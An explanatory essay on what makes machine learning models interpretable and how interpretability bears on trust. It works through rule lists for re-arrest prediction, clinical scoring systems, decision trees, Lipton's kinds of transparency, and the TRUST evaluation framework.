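# What makes a machine learning model interpretable, and should interpretability help people decide when to trust it?

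## What is an interpretable model, and what does it mean to trust one?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine learning model reaches its predictions. These models score loan applicants, flag patients at risk and estimate whether a defendant awaiting trial will be rearrested. Researchers have worked on making them understandable since at least the early 1990s, but still disagree about what makes a model interpretable and what interpretability should do for people deciding whether to trust one.

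Most of the argument concerns supervised learning, which starts from past cases. Each case has features, such as a person's age, and a label, which is the known outcome. During training, a computer searches many candidate formulas for one that turns the features into the right label as often as possible. Developers then test the result on cases that they held back, because a formula can score perfectly on its training cases by memorising them. The test score is a good guide to future performance only while new cases resemble the old ones. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that they often don't, because conditions change, sometimes as a result of people using the model.

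### A model small enough to follow by hand

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, trained a model on the records of people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a risk score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The label was whether the person faced a new criminal charge within two years ("re-arrest" is the usual shorthand). Of the 6,907 people with complete records, 46% did. The model is a rule list, a series of if-then statements that a user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits:

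1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

That is the whole model. Take a woman of 22 with two prior offences. The first rule covers only young men, so it does not apply. The second covers people of her age with her number of offences, so the model predicts re-arrest and the remaining lines no longer matter. If she had only one prior offence, she would match neither the second rule nor the third, and the last line would predict no re-arrest. Anyone can work through the rules in a few seconds and see both the prediction and the reason for it.

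Reading the list also reveals things that someone might object to. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested, but that a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences will not. The list doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge who cares about that knows to weigh it separately.

It looks like a rule of thumb that somebody jotted down, but a computer found it. The program, CORELS, searches for the list with the lowest value of

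(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ, lambda, is the price of an extra rule. Here the price was 0.005. A further rule therefore had to cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 people in a training set of 6,217. The program had about 122 possible conditions to choose from, which already makes nearly 1.8 million ways to pick and order three of them. CORELS copes by discarding whole families of lists as soon as a mathematical bound shows that none of them can beat the best list so far. What remains at the end is provably the best list for the training data, by that measure and with those conditions.

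Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and ran the search ten times, each time training on nine parts and testing on the remaining one. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, while predicting "no re-arrest" for everybody would already be right about 54% of the time. But COMPAS, the commercial risk score that these people had received, was right only 66.0% of the time on the same test cases.

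Seven of the ten runs produced the list above or a close variant. The other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, and the version on the paper's opening pages has "21 to 23" in place of "21 or 22". Anyone who compares the lists can see exactly whom these differences affect. For example, a 23-year-old with two prior offences may get either prediction, depending on the version.

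### Black boxes, and explanations added afterwards

Nobody can do the same with a large neural network. A network also turns features into a prediction by arithmetic. It multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function and feeds the output into another layer of the same kind. Each step is easy, but large networks have billions of weights. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to get through a billion of them, all for one prediction about one defendant. The strictest sense of transparency that Lipton discusses requires that a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time. He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but 32 years is well beyond the limits of human capacity.

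The network is also harder to understand because the numbers in its middle layers have no labels, while every line of the rule list mentions something with a name, such as age or prior offences. A person who had time to finish the network's calculation could confirm the prediction and still have no idea what about the defendant produced it. However, transparency depends more on a model's size and form than on its type. As Lipton notes, an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

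A model that people cannot follow is usually called a black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that is proprietary, so outsiders cannot see it. A model can be one without being the other. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin judges from its documentation that people could follow it if the company released it. A large network whose weights anyone can download is still a black box because it is too complicated to follow. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats opacity as relative to the person, since a model's developer, an expert in the field where it is used and a member of the public may each fail to understand different things about it.

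A developer who wants people to understand a model can build an interpretable one, under constraints that keep it understandable. CORELS, for example, does this by penalizing every rule. Alternatively, the developer can train a black box and then use a separate method to explain its behaviour. This post hoc explanation might be a simpler model that imitates the black box, a picture with the influential regions highlighted, or a few sentences of text.

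Suppose a court used a neural network trained on the Broward County records, and a post hoc method attributed its prediction for the 22-year-old woman to her age and prior offences. That explanation might be accurate, or it might omit half of what the network computed, and the judge could not tell which from the explanation alone. This is a doubt about faithfulness, which is how far an explanation describes what the model actually computes. The rule list does not raise this doubt, because the rule that explains its prediction also produced it.

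Authors disagree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that people can understand by construction, and "explainable" for a black box with a second model attached to explain it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) complain that much of the literature confuses the two. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds disagreement. Some authors treat interpretability as a precondition for explainability, some hold that explainable models are interpretable but not necessarily the reverse, and some use the words interchangeably. Of the 15 practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven said that the terms were interchangeable.

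Official documents don't settle the terminology either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses Rudin's usage in *AI RMF 1.0*, its framework for managing AI risks. There, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a paper for NIST, illustrates the difference with a car's check-engine light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. The international standards bodies do distinguish the two kinds of method, but ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) lists them, as "post hoc interpretation"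 and "inherently interpretable components", as separate routes to explainability.

Rudin's usage is the most helpful for a question about trust because it separates models that people can understand directly from models that need a second method to explain them. With the second kind, people have to trust the explanation method too.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students talked through their choices between human and AI help. They called AI "terrible at math" but still relied on it for maths problems late at night, because it was the only option.

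Trust is the student's attitude, which combines a belief that the chatbot will get the problem right with a willingness to bear the risk that it won't. This student has little trust in the chatbot. Trustworthiness is a property of the chatbot, namely whether it can solve the problem. It may well be able to, and then the student's low opinion is mistaken. Reliance is an action, and the student relies on the chatbot by copying its answer into the homework, whatever they think of it.

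In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) distinguish trust from trustworthiness, since people can trust a model that does not deserve it and withhold trust from one that does. They call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They also hold that trust requires risk, so if the homework doesn't count and the student has nothing to lose from a wrong answer, trust isn't involved. Trust is always trust to do something specific, which they call a contract. For example, a judge might trust the rule list to be right two times in three but not to treat young men fairly.

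Questionnaires can record whether people say they trust a model, but researchers need to observe people's choices to see whether they rely on its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on such choices and argues that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Overreliance can be hard to notice when a model is usually right. A student who copies every answer from a chatbot that is right nine times in ten will get good marks despite copying the wrong answers too.

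These definitions assume that there is a right answer and that somebody can eventually check it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studies how people choose among AI advisers, notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. A prediction of re-arrest can be checked, but the judge has to wait up to two years for the outcome. When making the decision, the judge can assess the model only by its past record and whatever can be learned about how it works.

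### The two questions

One dispute is over what should count as interpretable. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition is possible, because the constraints that make a model understandable and useful differ from one field to another. The alternative is to apply one criterion to every model, such as whether a person can work out its predictions by hand.

The other dispute is over what interpretability should do for trust. Lipton observes that many papers present it as a way to create trust. Rudin and colleagues reply that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and that people can decide not to trust the model.

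It is hard to define an interpretable model without deciding what it means to trust one. Lipton makes the general point that we have to ask what people want interpretability for before we can say which meaning of it is appropriate. The judge in the earlier example reads the first rule, sees that it predicts a future arrest for a 19-year-old with a clean record, and trusts the model less. If interpretability is meant to raise trust, the rule list failed, and a reassuring summary that skipped the first rule would have worked better. But if it is meant to help the judge decide whether to trust the model, the rule list succeeded and the summary would be worthless, because it leaves out the one rule the judge needed to see.

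## What does it mean for interpretability to depend on the domain?

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that "obeys a domain-specific set of constraints", which make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They give this definition in their first principle and add that the constraints can differ dramatically between domains. For example, a limit on the number of rules suits a model that predicts re-arrest but wouldn't help with one that identifies birds in photographs.

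The definition covers the model, its predictions and the data because people can't always understand all three. A judge can understand the whole rule list. Nobody can follow all the arithmetic in a bird-recognition network, but a birdwatcher may be able to see why it labelled one photograph as a sparrow. The definition mentions data because it also covers methods that make no predictions, such as programs that turn hundreds of measurements per cell into a map for biologists to look at. The constraint there is that the map has two dimensions.

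### The price of an extra leaf

Rudin and colleagues turn the definition into a search problem. The computer looks for the model f that minimises

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f).

Each zᵢ is one of the n training cases, with its features and its label. The loss measures how wrong the model is on that case. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the first term is the share of training cases the model gets wrong. The penalty, such as the number of rules, rises as the model becomes harder to understand. C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a simpler model. The constraint on the second line is a condition the model must meet even if that makes it less accurate, such as having no more than ten rules. The formula behind the re-arrest list is a special case, with the number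 of rules as the penalty and λ as C.

In lecture slides on the same material, Rudin and colleagues describe a soft constraint as "be sparse if it doesn't sacrifice accuracy" and a hard one as "be sparse". A sparse model has few features or rules. The description of the soft constraint is slightly inaccurate, because it does sacrifice accuracy once C is high enough.

Their worked example uses the second of three puzzles from *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991), which compared learning programs on imaginary robots. Each robot has six attributes: head shape, body shape, whether it smiles, what it holds, the colour of its jacket and whether it wears a tie. There are 432 possible robots. The programs saw 169 of them, each labelled as in or out of a certain class, and had to work out the rule.

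Rudin and colleagues show two decision trees for this problem. A decision tree asks one question after another, and each answer leads down a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. CART, a standard program from 1984, produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 75.74% of the training robots, or 128 of the 169. GOSDT, a program from 2020, produced one with nine leaves that was right on 81.07%, or 137 of them. The smaller tree also did better on the test set, by 73.15% to 69.44%. CART chooses its questions from the top down and never goes back to replace a bad one. GOSDT searches for the best whole tree, by the measure

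(share of training cases misclassified) + C × (number of leaves).

The nine-leaf tree beats the 16-leaf tree at any price, because it has both fewer errors and fewer leaves. The choice is harder when a simpler tree makes more mistakes. Suppose that there were also a tree with only three leaves that got 25% of the training robots wrong. (This one is invented for the comparison.) The lowest total wins:

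| Tree | Training error | Total at C = 0.005 | Total at C = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 leaves | 0.243 | 0.323 | 0.563 |
| 9 leaves | 0.189 | 0.234 | 0.369 |
| 3 leaves (invented) | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.310 |

The nine-leaf tree is better at the lower value of C and the three-leaf tree at the higher one. They tie when 0.1893 + 9C = 0.25 + 3C, at a C of about 0.010. The larger tree's six extra leaves prevent about ten mistakes among 169 robots, or a little over one and a half per leaf. Whether that justifies the larger tree depends on who has to read it and how serious a mistake is.

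Somebody has to choose C, and Rudin and colleagues offer two ways to do it. The developer can try several values and keep the one whose models predict best on held-back cases, or ask the users how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler model. Only the second method has to do with understanding, because the first favours whichever tree size predicts best.

The robots also show what can go wrong with counting leaves. Neither real tree is much good, given that only 142 of the 432 robots belong to the class and answering "no" every time would be right 67% of the time. The true rule is that a robot belongs if it has exactly two of these six features: a round head, a round body, a smile, a sword, a red jacket and a tie. That rule is easy to understand, but a tree that tests one attribute at a time needs at least 41 leaves to get every robot right, because each branch has to track how many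 of the features have appeared so far. At C = 0.01, that perfect tree would score 0.41, while the nine-leaf tree, which is wrong about nearly a fifth of the training robots, gets a better (lower) score of 0.28.

One of the programs that Thrun and colleagues report on avoided this by creating a new feature, the number of attributes that take their first value. It then needed only three rules, with one condition each, to classify every robot correctly. Counting leaves is a reasonable way to choose between two trees, but it doesn't show whether a tree is the wrong kind of model. Rudin and colleagues allow for this by treating the choice of model form as an interpretability constraint in its own right.

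### Tables

"Domain" can mean a field of work, such as medicine, or a kind of data, such as photographs. In Rudin and colleagues' examples, the kind of data mostly determines the form of the constraint. Doctors and courts both use short point scores because both work from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past strokes. The field of work then determines the details, such as which features should count and whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

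For data in tables, sparsity is usually part of what makes a model interpretable. Rudin and colleagues cite the finding from psychology that people can hold only seven things in mind at once, give or take two. A short model also makes it easier to check for typing errors and to ask what would happen if an input changed.

Scoring systems take this furthest. The user adds up a few small whole numbers and compares the total with a threshold. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient with more than 1 point screens positive and may need to come in for testing:

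| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A 45-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 and screens negative. Her doctor can see straight away that she would cross the threshold if her body mass index reached 40, or when she turns 60. With weights like 53.2 and −61.8, the calculation would work the same way, but few people could do it in their heads during an appointment.

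A developer can't safely meet the whole-number requirement by rounding the weights at the end. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with weights of 5.3 and 6.1 followed by a long tail of weights such as 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25. Rounding turns the tail into zeros, so the model loses all of those features, which may have mattered a lot together even though each mattered little. It is better to search only among whole-number models from the start, although this is a much harder calculation.

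Other constraints concern the order in which people use a model. In a falling rule list, the risk drops with each rule, so the people at highest risk match one near the top. Angelino and colleagues note that this makes it easier to tell whether somebody belongs to a high-risk group. A hospital might want this constraint so that staff can identify the most urgent patients with the fewest questions.

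Monotonicity requires that a prediction never falls, or never rises, as some feature increases and everything else stays the same. For example, a doctor might insist that predicted risk never goes down with age. Developers often apply this constraint to generalised additive models, which draw one curve for each feature and add up the heights of the curves to get a prediction. People can look at each curve separately, and Rudin and colleagues say that forcing a curve to go one way helps with interpretability when people have prior knowledge of the direction.

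### Photographs and physics

Sparsity doesn't make an image classifier interpretable, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find such a classifier interpretable if it used only a few pixels. For example, a model could consist of the single rule "if the 4,017th pixel is brown, predict sparrow". It would be as sparse as possible, and anyone could apply it by hand, but nobody could say what that pixel has to do with sparrows. The prediction might also change if the photographer moved slightly.

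When a model classifies a photograph, people want to know which parts mattered and what it identified them as. Rudin and colleagues therefore recommend networks that compare images with known examples. One of these, ProtoPNet, learned typical parts of 200 kinds of bird from training photographs. Given a new picture, it finds the patches that most resemble its stored parts and adds up points for each resemblance. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head looks like that of one clay-coloured sparrow in the training set and the wing bars look like those of another. It was about as accurate as black-box networks on the same birds.

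This is a weaker kind of understanding than the sleep apnoea score offers. A birdwatcher can judge whether the two heads look alike, but can't trace how the network calculated their similarity. Rudin and colleagues accept this limit. They distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and generally prefer the first kind for data in tables. But even partial understanding can expose a fault. If one of the "typical parts" in a model for reading mammograms were a scrap of text left on the training images, a doctor would see at once that it had nothing to do with cancer.

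In physics the constraint can be a law of nature. Suppose engineers want a network to predict how a cup of coffee cools. Coffee cools at a rate proportional to the gap between its temperature and the room's. During training, the engineers can calculate how far the network's predictions depart from this law at many moments, square those departures and add them to the loss. The network learns to follow the law, and it may need no measured temperatures beyond the starting one. Rudin and colleagues call such models interpretable in the sense that they follow the laws their developers gave them. They add that physicists might find a model uninterpretable if it did not follow the laws they already knew for a system.

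Calling the coffee network interpretable uses the word very broadly. It is still a neural network, and nobody can follow its weights any better than before. The physicist knows one important fact about its output, that the curve roughly obeys the law of cooling. This is useful knowledge of what the model does, but a person could have it without knowing anything about how the model does it. Rudin acknowledges the breadth of the category in her earlier paper, where an interpretable model is usually one whose form makes it "useful to someone" or which obeys structural knowledge of the domain. Such models range from fully transparent ones to ones with a single light restriction.

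### Why the simplest model may not win

Even for tabular data, a model with fewer features is not always better to use. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier authors who held that people resist explanations that seem too simple for a complicated matter. In lending, they suggest, it may be better to build several small models, for factors such as length of credit history and past defaults, and combine their results. The combined model is larger than a single sparse model, but each part corresponds to something a loan officer already thinks about. A doctor or court official who has to memorise the model, however, needs it to be short.

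They also imagine a physician who wants a score to predict seizures in critically ill patients. She has about 70 possible features. Her first attempt, using the rounding method, produces a model with only one feature. The model isn't very accurate, and it doesn't look reasonable to her because she expects age to matter a great deal.

Her second complaint is that she disagrees with the model, even though having only one feature makes it as easy to understand as a model can be. Monotonicity raises the same difficulty, since a curve that wobbles is as easy to read as one that climbs steadily but harder to believe. Some of what Rudin and colleagues call interpretability is therefore agreement with what experts already think.

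Agreement with experts is often useful, since a curve that wobbles for no medical reason has probably picked up noise. But experts can be wrong or leave something out. Rudin and colleagues mention a study that found a jump in the death rate at around retirement age. A developer who insisted on a smooth curve would have flattened that jump. They suggest keeping the smooth curve for age and adding a separate step at retirement, so that the model shows the jump. Somebody has to notice the jump first, and people currently design such features by hand.

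### Refining the measure

The imaginary physician did not know what she wanted until she saw a model that lacked it. Rudin and colleagues make a similar point in their fourth principle, that developers should expect to revise their measures of both performance and interpretability during a project. They say that in practice they build many interpretable models that meet the known constraints and ask experts to choose between them. The experts' reasons help refine the definition of interpretability for that problem.

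A better program would give the physician a range of scoring systems, all about as accurate as a much more complicated model. If some of them ignored age, she could add a rule that the model must use it. She could also require a false alarm rate below 20% when the score catches more than 70% of seizures. The program would narrow its search, and she would then adjust some of the points by hand and test the result on patients whose records weren't used in training. This process needs many models that predict almost equally well, which statisticians call a Rashomon set, because otherwise each new requirement would reduce accuracy.

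Working like this makes practical sense because few experts could write down everything they want in advance. But the standard then changes while the experts are looking at the models they are meant to judge by it. If they keep adding constraints until they like what they see, calling the final model interpretable may mean little more than that they approved of it. The physician's final test on new patients would catch a loss of accuracy, but nothing in the procedure tests whether other doctors can understand the score.

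### Where interpretability is not needed

Rudin and colleagues do not want every model to be interpretable. They list three kinds of decision for which it is "probably not needed":

- low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show;
- decisions for which the explanation would be trivial and the model is 100% reliable, such as reporting that a mammogram shows no lesion;
- decisions that a person can check or change afterwards, such as marking the chambers of the heart on a scan.

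The heart scan is the most convincing example. A cardiologist can check the computer's outline against the scan, and redraw the outline, without knowing how the computer drew it. A judge can't check a prediction of re-arrest this way.

The mammogram example is much less convincing. It depends entirely on the condition that the model be 100% reliable, and no hospital could be sure that a real model met it. There is little to say about why a healthy scan looks healthy, but a model that missed a tumour would also report "no lesion", so this is the answer a patient might most want somebody to be able to question. Rudin and colleagues are stricter about self-driving cars, arguing that even a very reliable car needs an interpretable vision system because otherwise there might be no way to find out why it crashed.

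### How much is enough, and who decides?

The definition requires constraints that make a model "more easily understood", but it sets no minimum for how understandable the model must be. For example, a tree with 500 leaves is easier to understand than one with 1,000. Rudin and colleagues concede that the model with the best score on their formula is not necessarily interpretable enough to use.

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 people to predict whether prostate cancer patients would be alive ten years after treatment. Their models added up the outputs of at least 100 decision trees. Without constraints, the predicted chance of survival sometimes rose as the cancer became more advanced. The researchers trained a second version in which nine features, including age and tumour stage, could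 only lower the prediction. The two versions distinguished survivors from the rest equally well, each scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Under Rudin and colleagues' definition, the second version has an interpretability constraint and is easier to understand than the first. A doctor knows that it will never predict a better outcome because a patient's stage is later. But no doctor could work through its 100 trees, so it also fits their description of a black box as a model too complicated for a human to understand. Vallon and colleagues had to use a separate explanation method to show six clinicians how the two versions had reached their predictions. A regulator who wanted to require interpretable models would have to decide whether this one counts, without help from the definition.

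The study also shows that a handful of doctors may end up deciding for a whole domain. Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians, asking how a rise in each feature would affect survival. They kept the features on which a majority agreed about the direction, then settled the final nine in discussion with their main clinical collaborator, who is also one of the paper's authors. It is hard to object to any of the nine, but patients had no say in choosing them.

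The data provide some check on such choices. When Vallon and colleagues imposed constraints that went against the clinicians' experience, the predictions got worse, so a drop in accuracy may reveal a badly mistaken constraint. But the clinicians' own constraints left accuracy unchanged when there was plenty of training data, so the reason for adopting them has to come from the clinicians rather than from the data.

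A single field can also contain several audiences, and the label "domain-specific" doesn't identify which one matters. A judge, a defendant and the engineer who maintains a risk score might each want something different from it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring developers to say who has to understand the model before they define anything else.

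In their slides, Rudin and colleagues suggest that people who want a rigorous definition of interpretability should perhaps start by defining "predictive performance". Nobody has a complete list of ways to measure a model's performance. There are dozens, including plain accuracy, versions that give some errors more weight, and the average time until a machine fails, and developers pick whichever suits the problem. Rudin and colleagues argue that a complete list of interpretability measures would be just as futile.

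The reply works against anyone who insists on a single measure. It also weakens the complaint about thresholds, since there is no general figure at which a model becomes "accurate", and developers manage without one. But the comparison fails in one respect, because users care about the share of wrong predictions itself, while the number of leaves is only a stand-in for whether people can understand the tree. The robot example shows how the number of leaves can be a poor guide to understanding, and only experiments with people can show how often this happens.

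### Writing the constraints down first

In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) adapt the formula of Rudin and colleagues to give a yes-or-no answer about whether a model is interpretable. They propose that experts in an industry state their requirements in advance. A model then counts as interpretable only if it meets all of them. This supplies the missing threshold and should prevent arguments in which one person finds a model clear and another doesn't.

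They set six requirements. The model must show exactly how each factor affects the price, show which pairs of factors interact and how, and rank the factors by importance. It must leave out factors that make little difference. Its prices must change smoothly as certain factors change, and they must move in the expected direction where that direction is known. For example, many motor insurers keep a bonus-malus score, which gets worse when a driver makes claims, and a worse score should generally lead to a higher premium.

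Their model gives each factor, and each chosen pair of factors, its own small network and adds up the results. An actuary can plot what each network does as a curve or a heat map without having to understand its weights. If the premium should only rise, or only fall, as a factor increases, the model treats this as a hard constraint and replaces that factor's network with a grid of values that can only move in that direction. Smoothness is a soft constraint, encouraged by a penalty for sharp bends. In most of their comparisons, the model predicted better than both traditional pricing models and black boxes.

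Not all of the six requirements can be checked with a clear yes or no. A computer can verify that a curve never falls, but Laub and colleagues leave it to whoever builds the model to judge how many factors are few enough. They drew the list from the research literature and from pricing models that the industry already regards as interpretable, without surveying practising actuaries. The first three requirements describe features those older models have always had, so the standard partly defines an interpretable model as one that resembles what actuaries already use.

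## What other criteria have been proposed, and can one definition fit every domain?

Laub and colleagues' six requirements apply only to insurance pricing, but other researchers have looked for criteria that would work for any model in any field. Lipton distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent: that they can follow the whole model, understand each of its parts, or understand the procedure that trained it. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

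### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Simulatability, the strict standard that a large neural network fails, concerns the whole model. It requires that a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton notes two versions of it, because the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can be very different. Suppose a decision tree asks 20 yes-or-no questions along every branch. A person can reach a prediction in a few minutes at most by answering 20 questions, but the whole tree has 2²⁰ leaves, or just over a million, which is too many for anyone to read. A defendant could therefore check her own prediction by hand, but a judge couldn't learn how the tree treats defendants in general by reading it.

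For this reason Lipton denies that decision trees, rule lists or linear models are interpretable by nature. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With 10,000 inputs, a person doing one multiplication a second would need nearly three hours for a single prediction. A small neural network that combines five inputs into three sums, and those three into one output, needs only 18 multiplications. Lipton thinks that people can disagree about what counts as a reasonable time, but only by several orders of magnitude, because human thought is limited. That is still a wide range, since a week is about four orders of magnitude longer than a minute.

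Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, weight and calculation, to have a meaning people can grasp, as when a question in a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". This excludes models whose inputs mean nothing to the reader, however simple the arithmetic. If a bank replaces the names of its features with codes before giving the data to a contractor, the contractor can calculate every prediction without knowing what any of them is based on.

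Lipton warns against accepting this standard blindly. The weight in a linear model seems to show how strongly a feature goes with the outcome, but it can change sign when the developer adds other inputs. His example is flu vaccination, and some invented figures show how this could happen:

| Group | Vaccinated people | Of whom caught flu | Unvaccinated people | Of whom caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
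| Aged 65 or over | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Under 65 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 24 (3%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 54 (5.4%) |

A model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a positive weight, because vaccinated people caught flu more often. When the developer adds age, the weight turns negative, because within each age group vaccinated people caught flu a third less often. Each weight is correct for its own model, but anyone who read the first as a sign that the vaccine causes flu would be wrong.

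Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, describe a real dispute of this kind from the lawsuit over race in Harvard admissions. A model built by the university's own research office gave a statistically significant weight of −0.418 to being Asian and not from a low-income family. When the expert supporting Harvard added more variables, the effect was no longer significant. The plaintiff's expert built on the original analysis and argued that Harvard was using race unfairly. Both sides had models with weights that anyone could read. Murdoch and colleagues regard both analyses as flawed, because such weights can show at most an association, not a cause.

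Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton (2016) found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. CORELS, the program behind the re-arrest list, offers one because its result is provably optimal. Such a guarantee matters to an engineer who has to retrain a model every month, but it is much less useful to a defendant, because a linear model with 10,000 inputs can have it and still be too large to understand.

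Lipton adds that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency. A judge can give reasons for a decision, but nobody can step through the calculation in the judge's brain.

### Being right about the world, right about the model, and useful to someone

Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and they set three requirements for an interpretation.

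Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, which developers usually measure on cases held back from training. An average score isn't enough, because a model may do much worse on one group of people. The model should also be stable, meaning that training it on slightly less data doesn't change it dramatically. By that standard, the exact age limits in the re-arrest list deserve little weight, because they varied between versions.

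Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned, so it is close to faithfulness. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. In genomics, for example, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same model.

One of their examples is a list of seven rules that predicts the risk of a stroke within a year for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Researchers built it from the records of 12,586 people with the condition. Someone over 60 who is paralysed on one side has a risk of 58.9%. Someone who matches none of the first five rules has a risk of 4.6% if they are 70 or younger, and 8.7% otherwise. The list predicts about as well as competing methods. It is itself the model, so it can't describe the model inaccurately. It is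 also relevant to a doctor deciding which patients need attention first.

But suppose a patient asks what she can do to lower her risk. The rules use only ages and diagnoses, not smoking, weight or medication. The list that helped her doctor is therefore irrelevant to her, even though it is accurate in both senses.

The other two requirements, predictive and descriptive accuracy, can also fail separately. A three-line rule may be described perfectly yet predict no better than chance, and a summary of an excellent black box may leave out half of what the model computes. Murdoch and colleagues think that developers often have to trade one against the other, because a model simple enough to describe exactly may fit complicated data less well. In their view, the choice should depend on the purpose, so someone auditing a model for discrimination may care more about descriptive accuracy.

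Their most alarming example is a model that did well on all three counts but would still have done harm. It estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death, using the records of 14,199 people, and learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data, but only because those patients had received aggressive care. A test on held-back records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, yet a hospital that used the uncorrected model to decide whom to admit would have turned away people who needed treatment. Predictive accuracy on past records therefore doesn't show how well a model will do once people act on its predictions. The researchers spotted the problem because the model was a generalised additive one, which let them look at each feature's effect separately.

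### Five tiers of evidence

The three requirements don't specify how much evidence a method of interpretation needs before people rely on it. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, complain that researchers often validate such methods on only a few examples. (Bin Yu also co-wrote the 2019 paper.) They propose a five-tier framework, TRUST, whose first tier is the three requirements. Despite its name, the framework grades methods and doesn't measure people's trust.

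Their main case is the iterative random forest. An ordinary random forest trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. The iterative version trains a forest several times, each time favouring features that were useful in the previous round. It then looks for features that repeatedly appear together on the same path through the trees, such as high levels of two proteins, and treats them as interacting. It repeats the process on resampled data and keeps only the combinations that recur.

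Biologists have used it to study how fruit fly embryos switch genes on, how human cells cut and rejoin RNA, and which genes contribute to a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Sanchez and Yu grade it as follows:

| Tier | What a method needs | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model that predicts well, and an interpretation that is faithful and relevant | Robust | Matched ordinary random forests on the fly data and beat them on human RNA (0.51 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect) |
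| 2 | Results that independent experts can check in the time they have | Partial | Heart biologists reviewed results without knowing which were random controls, but there can be too many candidates to review |
| 3 | Stable results that mean the same thing to everyone involved | Robust | Only recurring combinations survive, and they read as simple "A and B" rules |
| 4 | Success on dozens of different tasks | Partial | Three biological studies and some simulations |
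| 5 | New experiments that confirm what the method suggested | Robust | Laboratory tests confirmed four of five suggestions about heart disease |

The fifth tier provides the most convincing kind of evidence, because a new experiment can show that the method was wrong. But with only five tests, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Sanchez and Yu also count the fruit fly study at this tier, because experiments in the literature supported 16 of the 20 leading pairs of features. The tier requires new experiments prompted by the method, but these were not, and the same comparison with the literature already appears under the second tier.

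Sanchez and Yu say that the iterative random forest, which Yu helped develop, inspired the framework's core principles. The method's high marks therefore illustrate the tiers well but are weak evidence that these are the right tiers.

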